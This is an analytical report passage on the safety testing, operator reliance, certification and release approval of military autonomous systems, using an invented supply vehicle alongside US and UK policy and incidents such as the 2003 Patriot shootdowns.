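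A miss can happen because the operator did not see the soldier, or because the operator saw him and assumed that the vehicle would stop. Only the second is a problem of trust, and a better camera would not fix it. The Department of Defense recommends measuring whether operators perceive what is around them, understand it and can predict what will happen next. Testers could pause some runs and ask the operator where the nearest person is and what the vehicle is about to do. The Department also wants the measurements to account for stress, workload and fatigue, which are hard to reproduce with rested volunteers on a test range.

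An operator's intervention can itself be dangerous. The guidebook includes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an unmanned aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team analysed the aircraft with STPA after it had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before it flew. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the rules for handing control between person and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may not have been safe. In the supply vehicle, taking control does not prevent an accident if the operator then steers off the road, so testers should also record how each intervention ends.

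In 2017, Strausberger listed as open questions what this testing should measure, what results should count as a pass, and whether developmental testers, operational testers or trainers should do it. In 2025, the Department of Defense still described its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as neither comprehensive nor mature.

### Evidence that a function deserves reliance

Even an operator with perfect judgment needs something trustworthy to rely on. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, an analysis for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, breaks trustworthiness down into three conditions:

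1. When people use the system correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

Under the third condition, a machine can be untrustworthy even if its software does everything its designers intended. Tate's example is a self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act after hours of boredom. The supply vehicle would be untrustworthy for the same reason if its safety depended on an operator stopping it within 1.2 seconds.

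Tate's definition makes trustworthiness depend on the system's intended users as well as the system itself, whereas the 2025 guidebook treats it as a feature of the system. If specialists operate the vehicle in testing and ordinary drivers operate it in the field, its trustworthiness may fall even though the software hasn't changed. A test in which the vehicle's own engineers operate it is therefore poor evidence about the third condition.

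Tate calls a system "assured" when the responsible authority has enough justified confidence to permit its use in specified contexts. A system can be trustworthy but not assured if the evidence is missing. He compares this to early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than knowing how much weight it could bear. Armed forces therefore have to choose between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and limiting themselves to systems whose trustworthiness they can support with evidence.

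Tate objects to the popular idea of "building in" trust. He criticises the "Trust V", a development process proposed in 2016 in which engineers would apply "trust methods" at every stage. He argues that no existing methods let designers create the right kind of trust in advance, and that designers will often need trial and error with the people who will use the system. He also doubts that transparency is a general remedy, because an explanation that helps an operator decide when to step in won't usually satisfy a regulator.

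Commanders and operators also need different evidence, because a commander decides whether to permit the vehicle's use and an operator decides when to rely on it. Tate proposes that programmes use an assurance case to record each claim and the evidence it needs. This would replace "the vehicle deserves trust" with claims that testers can check, such as "trained operators will notice when the vehicle leaves its approved conditions".

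This clears up a good deal of confusion, but it doesn't solve the hardest technical problem. The first two conditions require showing that the function works dependably and does no harm, which existing analysis and testing can't fully show for a learned detector. Tate concludes that assured, trustworthy systems are "not beyond our abilities", partly because software tools for assurance cases already exist. Those tools organise evidence and can reveal what is missing, but they can't supply the missing evidence. The main practical gain is the third condition, because a programme that adopts it has to test the crew as well as the vehicle.

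### Qualifying software as the Navy qualifies a pilot

When the United States Navy clears an aircraft as safe to fly, it assumes a qualified pilot will fly it. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes pilot qualification as largely a "trust process". Helicopter pilots complete a syllabus and face an oral board, but they become aircraft commanders only once their commanding officer trusts their decisions in situations nobody planned for. The Navy has no established way to extend that trust to software that makes those decisions.

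Costello, a naval officer, started with a single task, landing a helicopter on unprepared ground. Pilots check the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, an escape route and the engine power available. He turned these checks into a specification of when the software may decide for itself, and analysed it with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. If the helicopter reaches one of the specification's limits, it must revert to known behaviour, as in runtime assurance.

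*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, a related paper by Costello, Jewell and Xu, examines 21 flights of a modified UH-1 helicopter between December 2017 and May 2018. Aurora Flight Sciences had developed the helicopter's landing software for the Office of Naval Research to help resupply Marines. A laser scanner surveyed the ground, the software chose a landing spot, and a test pilot sat on board ready to take over. The flights weren't a formal certification test, but the researchers sorted them into two groups to match the final stages of the Navy's normal process.

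The first stage, developmental testing, checks whether a system meets the terms of its contract. The researchers used six flights at a Marine base in Virginia as a substitute for this stage. The test team set out cases as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during the approach to see whether the helicopter would abort the landing. The researchers required 25 autonomous landings without a safety problem, and the helicopter made 33.

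Even so, the pilot sometimes disengaged the software. On one flight, the software picked one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both spots met every requirement, so the requirements were evidently incomplete. The software also stopped searching as soon as it found an acceptable spot, even if there was a better one nearby.

The second stage, operational testing, asks whether a system is suitable for its real mission. Fifteen flights at Twentynine Palms in the Californian desert stood in for this stage, most of them during an exercise in which Marines chose the landing sites. The researchers report 46 autonomous landings, though their flight-by-flight figures add up to 47. The helicopter coped well with dust, and once landed in what the pilot considered a full brownout. Plants and people's habits caused more trouble:

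- The software rejected sites with any obstacle about 11 inches high, including shrubs and tumbleweeds that the downwash would have blown away.
- Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice, and the software took the sandbags for obstacles and chose another spot.
- Marines needed water at an overgrown site, and the pilot had to land there by hand.

In the results table, the pilot agreed with every decision he rated on 13 of the 15 flights. The written account is less favorable, because in it he also disagreed with the software about a site on the first desert flight.

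The researchers showed the results to senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders. The officers all agreed that the software could not make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear the software for the mission, but they judged that none of its decisions in the desert would have led to an unsafe condition.

The software therefore failed as a pilot mainly because it was too cautious and too narrow, and a safety assessor might have accepted it for level, cleared sites. But the safety finding is weaker than it sounds, since even 79 landings without an unsafe decision would only put the failure rate below about 3.7% at 95% confidence. One pilot flew every mission and supplied the opinions on the desert landings, and one of the three researchers was a test pilot at Aurora. The negative verdict is also limited, because Aurora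 built the system as a demonstration with large safety margins. The study is still useful for comparing the two kinds of test, as the system had passed its contract requirements and less than four weeks in the field exposed gaps that those requirements had missed.

### Widening authority one task at a time

The officers compared the software with a fully qualified pilot, which is a demanding standard for a first approval. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which a system can be approved for a few tasks in limited operations, and for more as it matures. Testers break a mission down into tasks, stage each one in realistic scenarios and measure such things as accuracy, time and safety. The helicopter might then be approved for cleared sites but not for overgrown ones.

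A programme can base its pass marks on human performance standards. For example, it could measure how often trained drivers fail to stop for a dummy in tall grass, by day and by night, and require the supply vehicle to do at least as well. The Department acknowledges that a suitable human standard may not exist, that some standards rest on expert opinion, and that standards may be hard to adapt to new kinds of machine. It was still developing tools for this method when the guidebook came out.

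An average can also hide a dangerous difference, so the standard has to apply to each set of conditions separately. Suppose human drivers and the vehicle both miss 2% of the people they encounter. The drivers' misses are spread evenly over all kinds of ground, but the vehicle's all occur in tall grass, which accounts for 4% of encounters. The vehicle matches the human standard overall, yet it misses half the people in tall grass. Soldiers there are 25 times as likely to be missed as they would be by a human driver.

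Certification by task also needs a design that can switch individual functions on and off. The gap assessment called this flexible autonomy, and its team expected work on it to also help with verification and validation. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide discusses command and control under the same heading. Because a human must be able to revoke the software's authority at any time, a programme can widen that authority as evidence accumulates and withdraw it when something goes wrong.

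The supply vehicle might first be allowed to drive only on a closed depot road in daylight. Night driving would need its own trials, because successful daytime runs reveal little about how well the camera works in the dark. If the vehicle later failed to detect a soldier at night, the commander could withdraw permission for night driving and continue daytime deliveries. With an all-or-nothing approval, the commander would have to either take the whole fleet out of service or accept the risk.

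A machine's authority may also have to shrink during a mission, for example when dust covers a sensor. Costello's dissertation explores how to find the point at which sensors no longer give a machine enough information to decide. He ran 729 simulations that combined different levels of error in six radar and infrared measurements, fitted equations to predict the resulting position error, and checked them against 25 random cases. A programme could use such predictions to hand control back before the machine's information about its surroundings becomes too poor. The work was entirely in simulation, and sensor errors in the field may not follow the modelled patterns.

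Repeated attempts at certification make it more likely that a vehicle will pass by chance. Suppose the vehicle is certified to drive at night once it completes 300 encounters in a row without a failure, and after each failure the count restarts from zero with a new version of the software. A vehicle that fails one encounter in 100 has a 4.9% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the new versions are no better than the old, it is more likely than not to have passed by the 14th attempt. If it passed on the 14th, the certificate would show the 300 clean encounters but not the 13 failed attempts before them. The authority therefore needs to see every attempt, and some evidence that each new version removed the fault.

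### Trust without safety

The reassuring display in the invented test made operators step in less often without changing how dangerous the vehicle was. Real attempts to win trust can also be unrelated to safety. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

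Experience can mislead in the same way. If the supply vehicle mishandles an encounter with a person lying in its path only once in 10,000 trips, nearly every crew will see only good behaviour, and their trust will grow because such encounters are rare. Proponents of validation through trust can reply that they would measure reliance in staged failures and count misplaced trust as an error. That answers the objection as long as the programme does this and doesn't treat a rise in reported trust as a result in itself.

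A harder problem is that tests for people leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a person lying down or notice a fallen road sign. An oral board can question a pilot about a few emergencies and infer sound judgment in other emergencies, because human abilities tend to occur together. The helicopter software could measure a slope from the air to a stricter standard than the aircraft needed, but it couldn't interpret sandbags at a landing site. Strausberger likewise notes that today's autonomy lacks human values, empathy and other things that guide people's decisions.

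Testers can add checks for these hidden abilities, as Costello began to do by breaking down the pilot's task. But they can add only the checks they think of, and the helicopter's requirements didn't rule out a site too close to people. Another option is to approve the machine only where it needs little judgment, such as on cleared and marked sites. This is more convincing, but someone must then notice when a site no longer fits that description. If that person is the operator, the judgment has moved from the software to the crew, and the programme must test whether the crew can exercise it from where they sit.

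Good results may also fail to carry over from tests to the field. Tate describes software that helped doctors find more cancers in medical images in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. He mentions one explanation, the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. Operators on a test range who expect the vehicle to fail every tenth run will watch it closely. On a real route, the same people may see no failure for years, and Tate stresses that people monitor a task badly when they have nothing else to do.

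Machines face a similar gap between test and use, as the move from Virginia to the Californian desert shows. Users widen it by finding new purposes for their equipment. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a guided bomb designed for buildings and other fixed targets, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. A task certificate for the supply vehicle does not cover carrying wounded soldiers, but in an emergency somebody will use the vehicle for that.

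The usual remedies are to state the certified conditions narrowly and to watch for changes after release. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept the software's advice. For example, a crew that accepts every route within a second has probably stopped checking them. Such monitoring could reveal overtrust before an accident happens, but a high acceptance rate may also mean that the routes are good, so it has to be compared with the quality of the routes.

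### When the operator counts as protection

Evidence about reliance could be useful in the existing safety process. The example criteria in MIL-STD-882E's appendix lower the risk of a software defect from High to Serious if an independent interlock or human action remains to prevent a mishap. Programmes can claim a watching operator as that protection without showing that the operator would react. A reliance test would show whether the claim is justified, which it clearly wouldn't be if the operator had a 40% miss rate.

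The evidence would have to come from testing the people who will use the vehicle, at their normal workload and with a realistic time to react. The test would need enough staged failures to bound the miss rate, and some would have to follow long uneventful periods. It would also need to include the conditions in which the detector fails, because an operator looking at the same camera image may not see the soldier in the grass either. A high success rate on easier failures would then be misleading.

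The benefit can be large if the operator reliably catches unsafe actions. To meet the supply vehicle's target of one accident in three million trips with operators who catch 60% of its unsafe actions, the vehicle may act unsafely only once in 1.2 million trips. If they catch 99%, it may do so once in 30,000 trips. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence would take 299 staged failures with no misses, which is feasible. But a person can catch 99% of failures only with enough time and a clear view, and an operator has neither when a soldier steps out from behind a truck.

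In both cases, the programme still has to find out how often the vehicle acts unsafely. Good operators make a higher rate acceptable, but testing them cannot measure the rate itself. The reliance test also depends on knowing when the vehicle is unsafe, since testers could score the 200 runs only because they knew which 20 were unsafe. If they had not staged a person lying in tall grass, an operator who trusted the vehicle completely there would have lost no marks.

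Operators who recognize that a vehicle is unsafe will keep stopping it or leave it at the depot. That prevents accidents but doesn't make the vehicle fit for use. When the command link fails, or the vehicle runs with the human outside the loop, nobody can step in, so the operators' judgment, even if it tested well, can't prevent an accident on that part of the route.

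## Deciding on release and checking safety afterwards

When the supply vehicle is ready for a release decision, its programme may have an unfinished code analysis, several hundred staged encounters, a verified monitor and a reliance test. Someone has to decide whether these together justify letting the vehicle drive among soldiers. An assurance case, or safety case, can help by showing a reviewer which tests each conclusion depends on.

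### An assurance case for one road

Suppose the programme asks for a narrow first approval, as in task-based certification, to make deliveries along a closed depot road in daylight. A short case, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle runs someone over on fewer than one trip in three million |
| Operating conditions | Fenced road, daylight, no fog or snow, at most 5 metres per second, verges mown below 10 centimetres, one named software version |
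| Argument about exposure | Someone gets in the vehicle's way on at most one trip in 10,000 |
| Argument about stopping | When someone does, the vehicle fails to stop in at most one case in 300 |
| Evidence about exposure | Crewed trucks made 6,000 trips on the road in a year, and their cameras recorded nobody in the way |
| Evidence about stopping | 900 staged encounters without a failure, and a verified monitor that brakes for any tall obstacle within 10 metres |
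| Remaining doubts | People lying flat, low sun, dirt on both sensors, a gate left open |

The two arguments support the claim because 1/10,000 × 1/300 is one in three million. The monitor's 10 metres allow for the 7.75 metres the vehicle needs to stop from 5 metres per second on wet ground, according to the braking formula, and for the scanner's reading, which may be wrong by another 2 metres.

A reviewer would probably question the truck records first. At 95% confidence, 6,000 trips without an encounter show only that people get in the way on fewer than one trip in 2,000. Combined with the stopping figure, this means at most one accident in 600,000 trips, which is five times the target rate. To meet the target, the programme could either record another 24,000 trips without an encounter or show that the vehicle fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,500. The second option would take about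 4,500 staged encounters, or 750 hours at ten minutes each.

Even then, if two results each have 95% confidence, we can only guarantee at least 90% confidence that both are right. To guarantee 95% overall, each needs 97.5%, which takes about 36,900 clean trips and 1,105 clean encounters.

The reviewer would next ask whether the staged encounters resemble the real ones. Suppose half the real encounters happen when people cross the road at the end of a shift, when the sun is low, but only 45 of the 900 staged encounters took place in low sun. If the vehicle fails once in 50 encounters in low sun and never at other times, the testers had a 40% chance of seeing no failures. In use, the vehicle would fail once in 100 encounters, three times as often as the safety case allows.

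The same goes for people lying down, whom the scanner may miss. If the dummy was lying flat in 30 of the staged encounters, the lack of failures shows only that the vehicle fails to detect such people less than about one time in ten.

The operating conditions need someone responsible for them, as well as limits. Someone has to mow the verges, check the gate and have the authority to stop deliveries if either is neglected. A safety case that lists "fenced road" without naming that person depends on a condition that nobody may be checking.

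Assurance cases can also do harm if people write them to confirm what they already believe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the dangers that led to the fire. He partly blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying. To avoid that mistake, reviewers have to start by asking what would make the safety claim false.

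### Who signs in the United States

Under long-standing Pentagon acquisition policy, the level of a risk determines who can accept it. The programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. A Serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. A High risk goes to the component acquisition executive, the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

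These titles are changing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Army guidance from October 2026 provides for a "Portfolio Acquisition Executive for Autonomy" with centralised acquisition authority.

The vehicle's detector has criticality index 1 and nobody can complete its code analysis, so its risk counts as High by default. The decision therefore goes to the top official, however good the assurance case is and even if the vehicle will only use one fenced road. This ensures that someone senior knows which evidence is missing. It may also tempt programme staff to call the analysis complete so that the decision stays at a lower level.

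Safety boards review a weapon before anyone accepts its risk. The Navy and the Air Force each have one for conventional weapons. A board questions the engineers, records its findings and gives advice, but does not accept the risk itself. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes an additional joint review for any weapon that more than one service might use. This review covers storage, handling and transport as well as firing, and leads to a formal safety endorsement.

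Hall, then an autonomy analyst on the Joint Staff, thought this practice would need only "minor modification" for autonomous systems. That was optimistic, since Demmick and Fornoff still saw no meaningful safety guidance or policy a year later. The review he describes was tied to a process for setting joint requirements. The Pentagon ordered that process closed in August 2025, so the review may have a different place in a new programme.

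Operational testers separately assess whether ordinary troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work for major programmes and reports independently of the people buying the system. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A poor test report can influence the release decision, but the testers don't accept the safety risk either.

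For the supply vehicle, then, a board may judge the gun and testers may judge the deliveries, but only the acquisition official, who accepts the risk that the vehicle runs someone over, has to weigh the whole case.

### The senior review and its limits

Some weapons need higher-level approval. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 original. It requires a senior review of autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

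The review happens twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

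The supply vehicle would probably never go through this review, because its gun fires only with an operator's approval, which makes it semi-autonomous. If the detector fails to notice a person, it can cause a death that nobody approved, but the directive is about choosing targets. A function can therefore be among the hardest to verify and still not be subject to the most demanding review.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 2023 text applies unless a newer edition has replaced it.

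A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a rapid update sped up fielding and compressed testing. The worry is reasonable, since an update can shorten the review without removing any of its criteria. But yearly revisions could also bring in better test methods sooner, as the first two editions were roughly ten years apart.

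### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

Three days after the presidential memorandum, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would write much of the directive into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require a review before prototyping or formal development and another before fielding. In the first review, officials would check that the design limits risks to people who aren't targets and that adequate test plans exist. In the second, they would check that safety features are in place, operators can exercise judgment, and someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and how troops use the system.

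Under the directive, any of three officials can block a weapon. The bill would instead give both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would have to consult the vice chairman before fielding but wouldn't need his agreement. A single decision-maker would be faster and easier to hold responsible, but the under secretary also leads the department's work on developing new technology.

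Parts of the bill are loosely drafted. It sorts autonomous weapons into those that pose "little to no risk" to human life if they fail and those that pose a moderate to high risk, but sets the same review requirements for both. For other AI capabilities, the higher risk level depends on private data or damage to the mission, with no mention of injury.

It also exempts unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that aren't weapons. If the Army removed the machine gun from the supply vehicle, the vehicle would need neither the reviews nor the bill's operational tests, though it could still crush a soldier. This boundary is sensible for a rule about weapons, but as a rule for the safety of autonomous functions, it leaves out most of the vehicles that drive around troops.

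According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included a close version of the bill in its draft annual defense bill. The committee text would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive adversaries. In the same year, the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

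The committee approved the defense bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill then stalled over other matters. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to open debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, and that the House passed its own version eight days later. The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so some form of incident reporting has a better chance of surviving than a provision that only one chamber wants.

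The Senate text is not binding until Congress negotiates and passes the final bill, which it had not yet done in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Another part of the Senate draft, however, would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to carry out operational tests, the National Law Review notes. Its testers would understand the machines and could work quickly, but they would report to a commander whose job is to get those machines into service. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* raised doubts about whether the final bill would support the new command.

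### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which all ministry staff must follow, requires confidence in an AI system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". It deliberately sets no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and keep judging it for as long as the system exists.

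For the supply vehicle, a detector that only draws boxes on an operator's screen would need less evidence than the same detector used to steer the vehicle among soldiers. The American control categories make a similar distinction, but they lead to a fixed list of tasks. The British rule avoids requiring a code analysis that nobody can perform, but two risk owners could reach opposite decisions from the same 900 encounters, and the rule provides no way to tell which of them was right.

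If an AI component carries a major risk or worse, the project should also record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at the appropriate level. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, it must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the robot was designed for and those of military use, and test the AI in military conditions. For example, a detector built for city delivery robots may never have been exposed to a soldier in camouflage lying behind a rifle, or to an enemy trying to fool it.

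A project that can't comply with a requirement may tailor the rules, provided it assesses and manages the added risk. This resembles the American option of accepting a High risk when a task remains incomplete.

Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (2024), argue that Britain's existing structure has a deeper problem. The lead author is a Royal Navy weapon engineer who works on mine disposal. They explain that the Navy divides responsibility for safety in two. Equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate", while training authorities and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Civilian driving is regulated the same way, with a roadworthiness certificate for the car and a licence for the driver.

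Equipment authorities can't assess a learned autonomous function with their usual software certificates, and training authorities know how to train people but not how to check training data. The paper therefore proposes a third question, whether the system is "safe to operate itself safely", for specialists in data and machine learning to answer. The other two questions would remain, because the vehicle's brakes would still need checking and the soldiers at the depot would still need training.

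It describes an imaginary warship whose AI detects a fire in a machinery space. The AI calculates that the engineers inside can't put the fire out or escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve, so it seals the compartment and floods it with gas, killing the engineers but saving the ship. Inspecting the valves wouldn't show whether this decision was right, and no crew member made it, so there is no one whose training could be examined.

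The US Navy has the same division, since it clears an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. The proposal would at least make somebody responsible for the gap. But a new certificate doesn't provide a new test method, and the specialists would lack a specification, just as everyone else does. The evidence is also thin so far. The researchers interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry, most of whom confused automated functions with autonomous ones. At publication, the researchers were still checking their assurance model through further interviews and had not tried it on a real system. They do expect that some systems will never pass, and they ask whether a project needs autonomy at all.

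In Britain, as in the United States, more senior people handle more serious risks. Commanding officers manage minor risks, and major ones go up a chain of "duty holders", a structure that dates from the Haddon-Cave review. A commanding officer may break the rules in an emergency if the reason is good enough, but remains accountable for the result.

### Which evidence survives an update

The case for the depot road covers one software version. If the developers retrain the detector, the truck records and the braking measurements still apply, but the 900 encounters took place with the old detector. Repeating them takes 150 hours, and developers who update the software monthly may not be willing to spend that long on each update.

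It can avoid this by running the encounters with the detector switched off, so that only the monitor can stop the vehicle. If the monitor fails in fewer than one encounter in 300, the vehicle will do at least as well with any detector, because an accident can happen only if the monitor fails. This holds even if the detector and monitor don't fail independently, but it assumes that a new detector won't lead the vehicle into situations that the monitor's tests left out, such as sharp turns towards people standing beside the road. The monitor alone can't protect someone lying flat, so each new detector still needs to be tested for that case.

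Under the U.S. Senate bill, changes to a system after its first operational tests would need enough verification and testing to show that critical safety features have not got worse. Any new operating state would need extra tests as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. However, each approval would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would count as approved.

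A vehicle with monthly updates would go through 36 versions in that time. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of making the vehicle worse than its target without anyone noticing. The chance that at least one of the 36 does so is then slightly over half. The bill's retesting rule is meant to catch such changes, but a developer could argue that a retrained detector is a similar variant, since its code may be identical and only the weights have changed.

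Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 address a related problem, the growing use of AI to write code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A reviewer can check a changed braking rule by reading the code, but would learn almost nothing from reading a detector's new weights.

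A memo on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and must give a signed explanation for any refusal. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance in November, so some details may have changed.

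Much of this is sensible, since two services gain little from repeating each other's tests and a base without defences is also in danger. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a "material change". An engineer can usually tell whether a new mounting bracket adds risk, but has to test a retrained target recogniser to find out. A reviewer who must justify a refusal in writing has a reason to assume that the test isn't needed.

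### Watching for changed conditions

Accidents are too rare to serve as a warning that risk has risen. If the supply vehicle's risk rose tenfold, to one accident in 300,000 trips, a fleet making 30,000 trips a year would still most likely have no accidents that year. The programme therefore needs to monitor events that happen more often.

The monitor's interventions are a good candidate for tracking after release. Suppose the monitor stopped the vehicle on 2% of trips during testing. The programme should then expect about four stops in 200 trips. If it investigates whenever there are ten or more, the chance of a false alarm in those 200 trips is less than 1%. If the true rate has risen to 6%, perhaps because the detector performs badly around autumn leaves, the programme has about a three in four chance of noticing within the same 200 trips.

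Vehicle logs don't record every near miss. If the detector and the scanner both miss a soldier lying in the grass, and the soldier rolls out of the way, the log shows an ordinary trip and only the soldier can report what happened. A repository of near misses, like the one in the Senate text, would therefore need reports from people on the ground as well as data from the machines. Soldiers won't send those reports if they expect to be blamed for being in the vehicle's path.

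Operating conditions also need monitoring. If a new canteen opened across from the depot and tripled the number of encounters between the vehicle and people on the road, the vehicle would be three times as likely to run someone over, even with the same software and a perfect test record. Counting people on the road would reveal the increase.

### Two shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when wartime conditions differ from those a system was set up for. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, in findings published in 2004, said the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

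The classification criteria covered many types of such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq. Training had prepared the crew to react quickly, with little attention to false alarms. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system again misidentified an aircraft as a missile.

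In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force reported that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, a weakness many training exercises had already shown. It described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This suited defending against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties.

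Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. At that rate, an exercise with 100 sorties would have had about a 0.5% chance of a shootdown, and testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties, more than the coalition flew, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ordinary trials were therefore unlikely to reveal the problem through a shootdown. The poor identification results were the warning, and they were still unresolved when the system was used in the war.

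The British board could only infer that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The public summary doesn't state how often the Patriot misclassified friendly aircraft before the war, so an outsider can't tell whether an assurance case written in 2002 would have contained the evidence to stop the system's release.

### Drone boats that hit each other

More recent failures have occurred during tests. In August 2025 Reuters reported that, during a US Navy trial off California the month before, one unmanned boat had stalled and another had run into its side, gone over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks before the trial, an unmanned boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. He was rescued. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats'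 own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

Trials are meant to find such faults, and nobody died, but both accidents involved states that a test plan built around missions can easily leave out. A stopped boat is an obstacle to the others, even if stopping was the safe thing for it to do. A boat under tow is supposed to be passive, so people near it may take fewer precautions. The first case for the supply vehicle has the same omission, since it covers driving on the depot road but not loading, towing or repair, when people are closest to the tracks.

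Reuters' account doesn't establish which of these situations the boats had handled successfully in earlier tests or simulations, whether the software had changed since then, or how much the operators were to blame. The collisions are evidence that the combination of boats, software and procedures was not ready, but without those facts they can't show whether better testing would have caught the faults.

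### Taking approval back

Reuters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with one of the software suppliers after the accidents. Stopping is relatively easy at that stage, because no unit depends on the boats. Once the supply vehicle has been in service for two years, the depot may have reassigned its drivers, and a commander who withdraws approval has to find another way to deliver ammunition.

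Withdrawal also has a wider scope for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. If a vehicle fails to notice a soldier because of a weakness in its detector, every vehicle with the same version has that weakness, so grounding only the one that had the accident would leave the others running with it. When a human driver makes the same mistake, the commander can take just that driver off the road.

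This decision can be easier if the assurance case lists in advance the events that end the approval. On the depot road, deliveries could stop at once if a vehicle touches anyone, if ten monitor stops occur in 200 trips, if the gate camera counts more people than the limit in the case, or if a vehicle is found running a version not listed there. The officer on duty should be able to stop deliveries without asking the official who accepted the risk, but restarting them should require that official's signature. The depot also has to keep enough trained drivers to take over the same day.

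## Moving new methods from research into military practice

The 2018 gap assessment suggested that the team could close the gap in testing autonomous functions by working with the science and technology community to mature new methods, and with the G-48 system safety committee to change MIL-STD-882 to match. Neither group can put a method into a contract. The science and technology community funds and carries out research, G-48 writes standards for industry, and the Air Force maintains MIL-STD-882 for all the services.

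### The two bodies in the footnote

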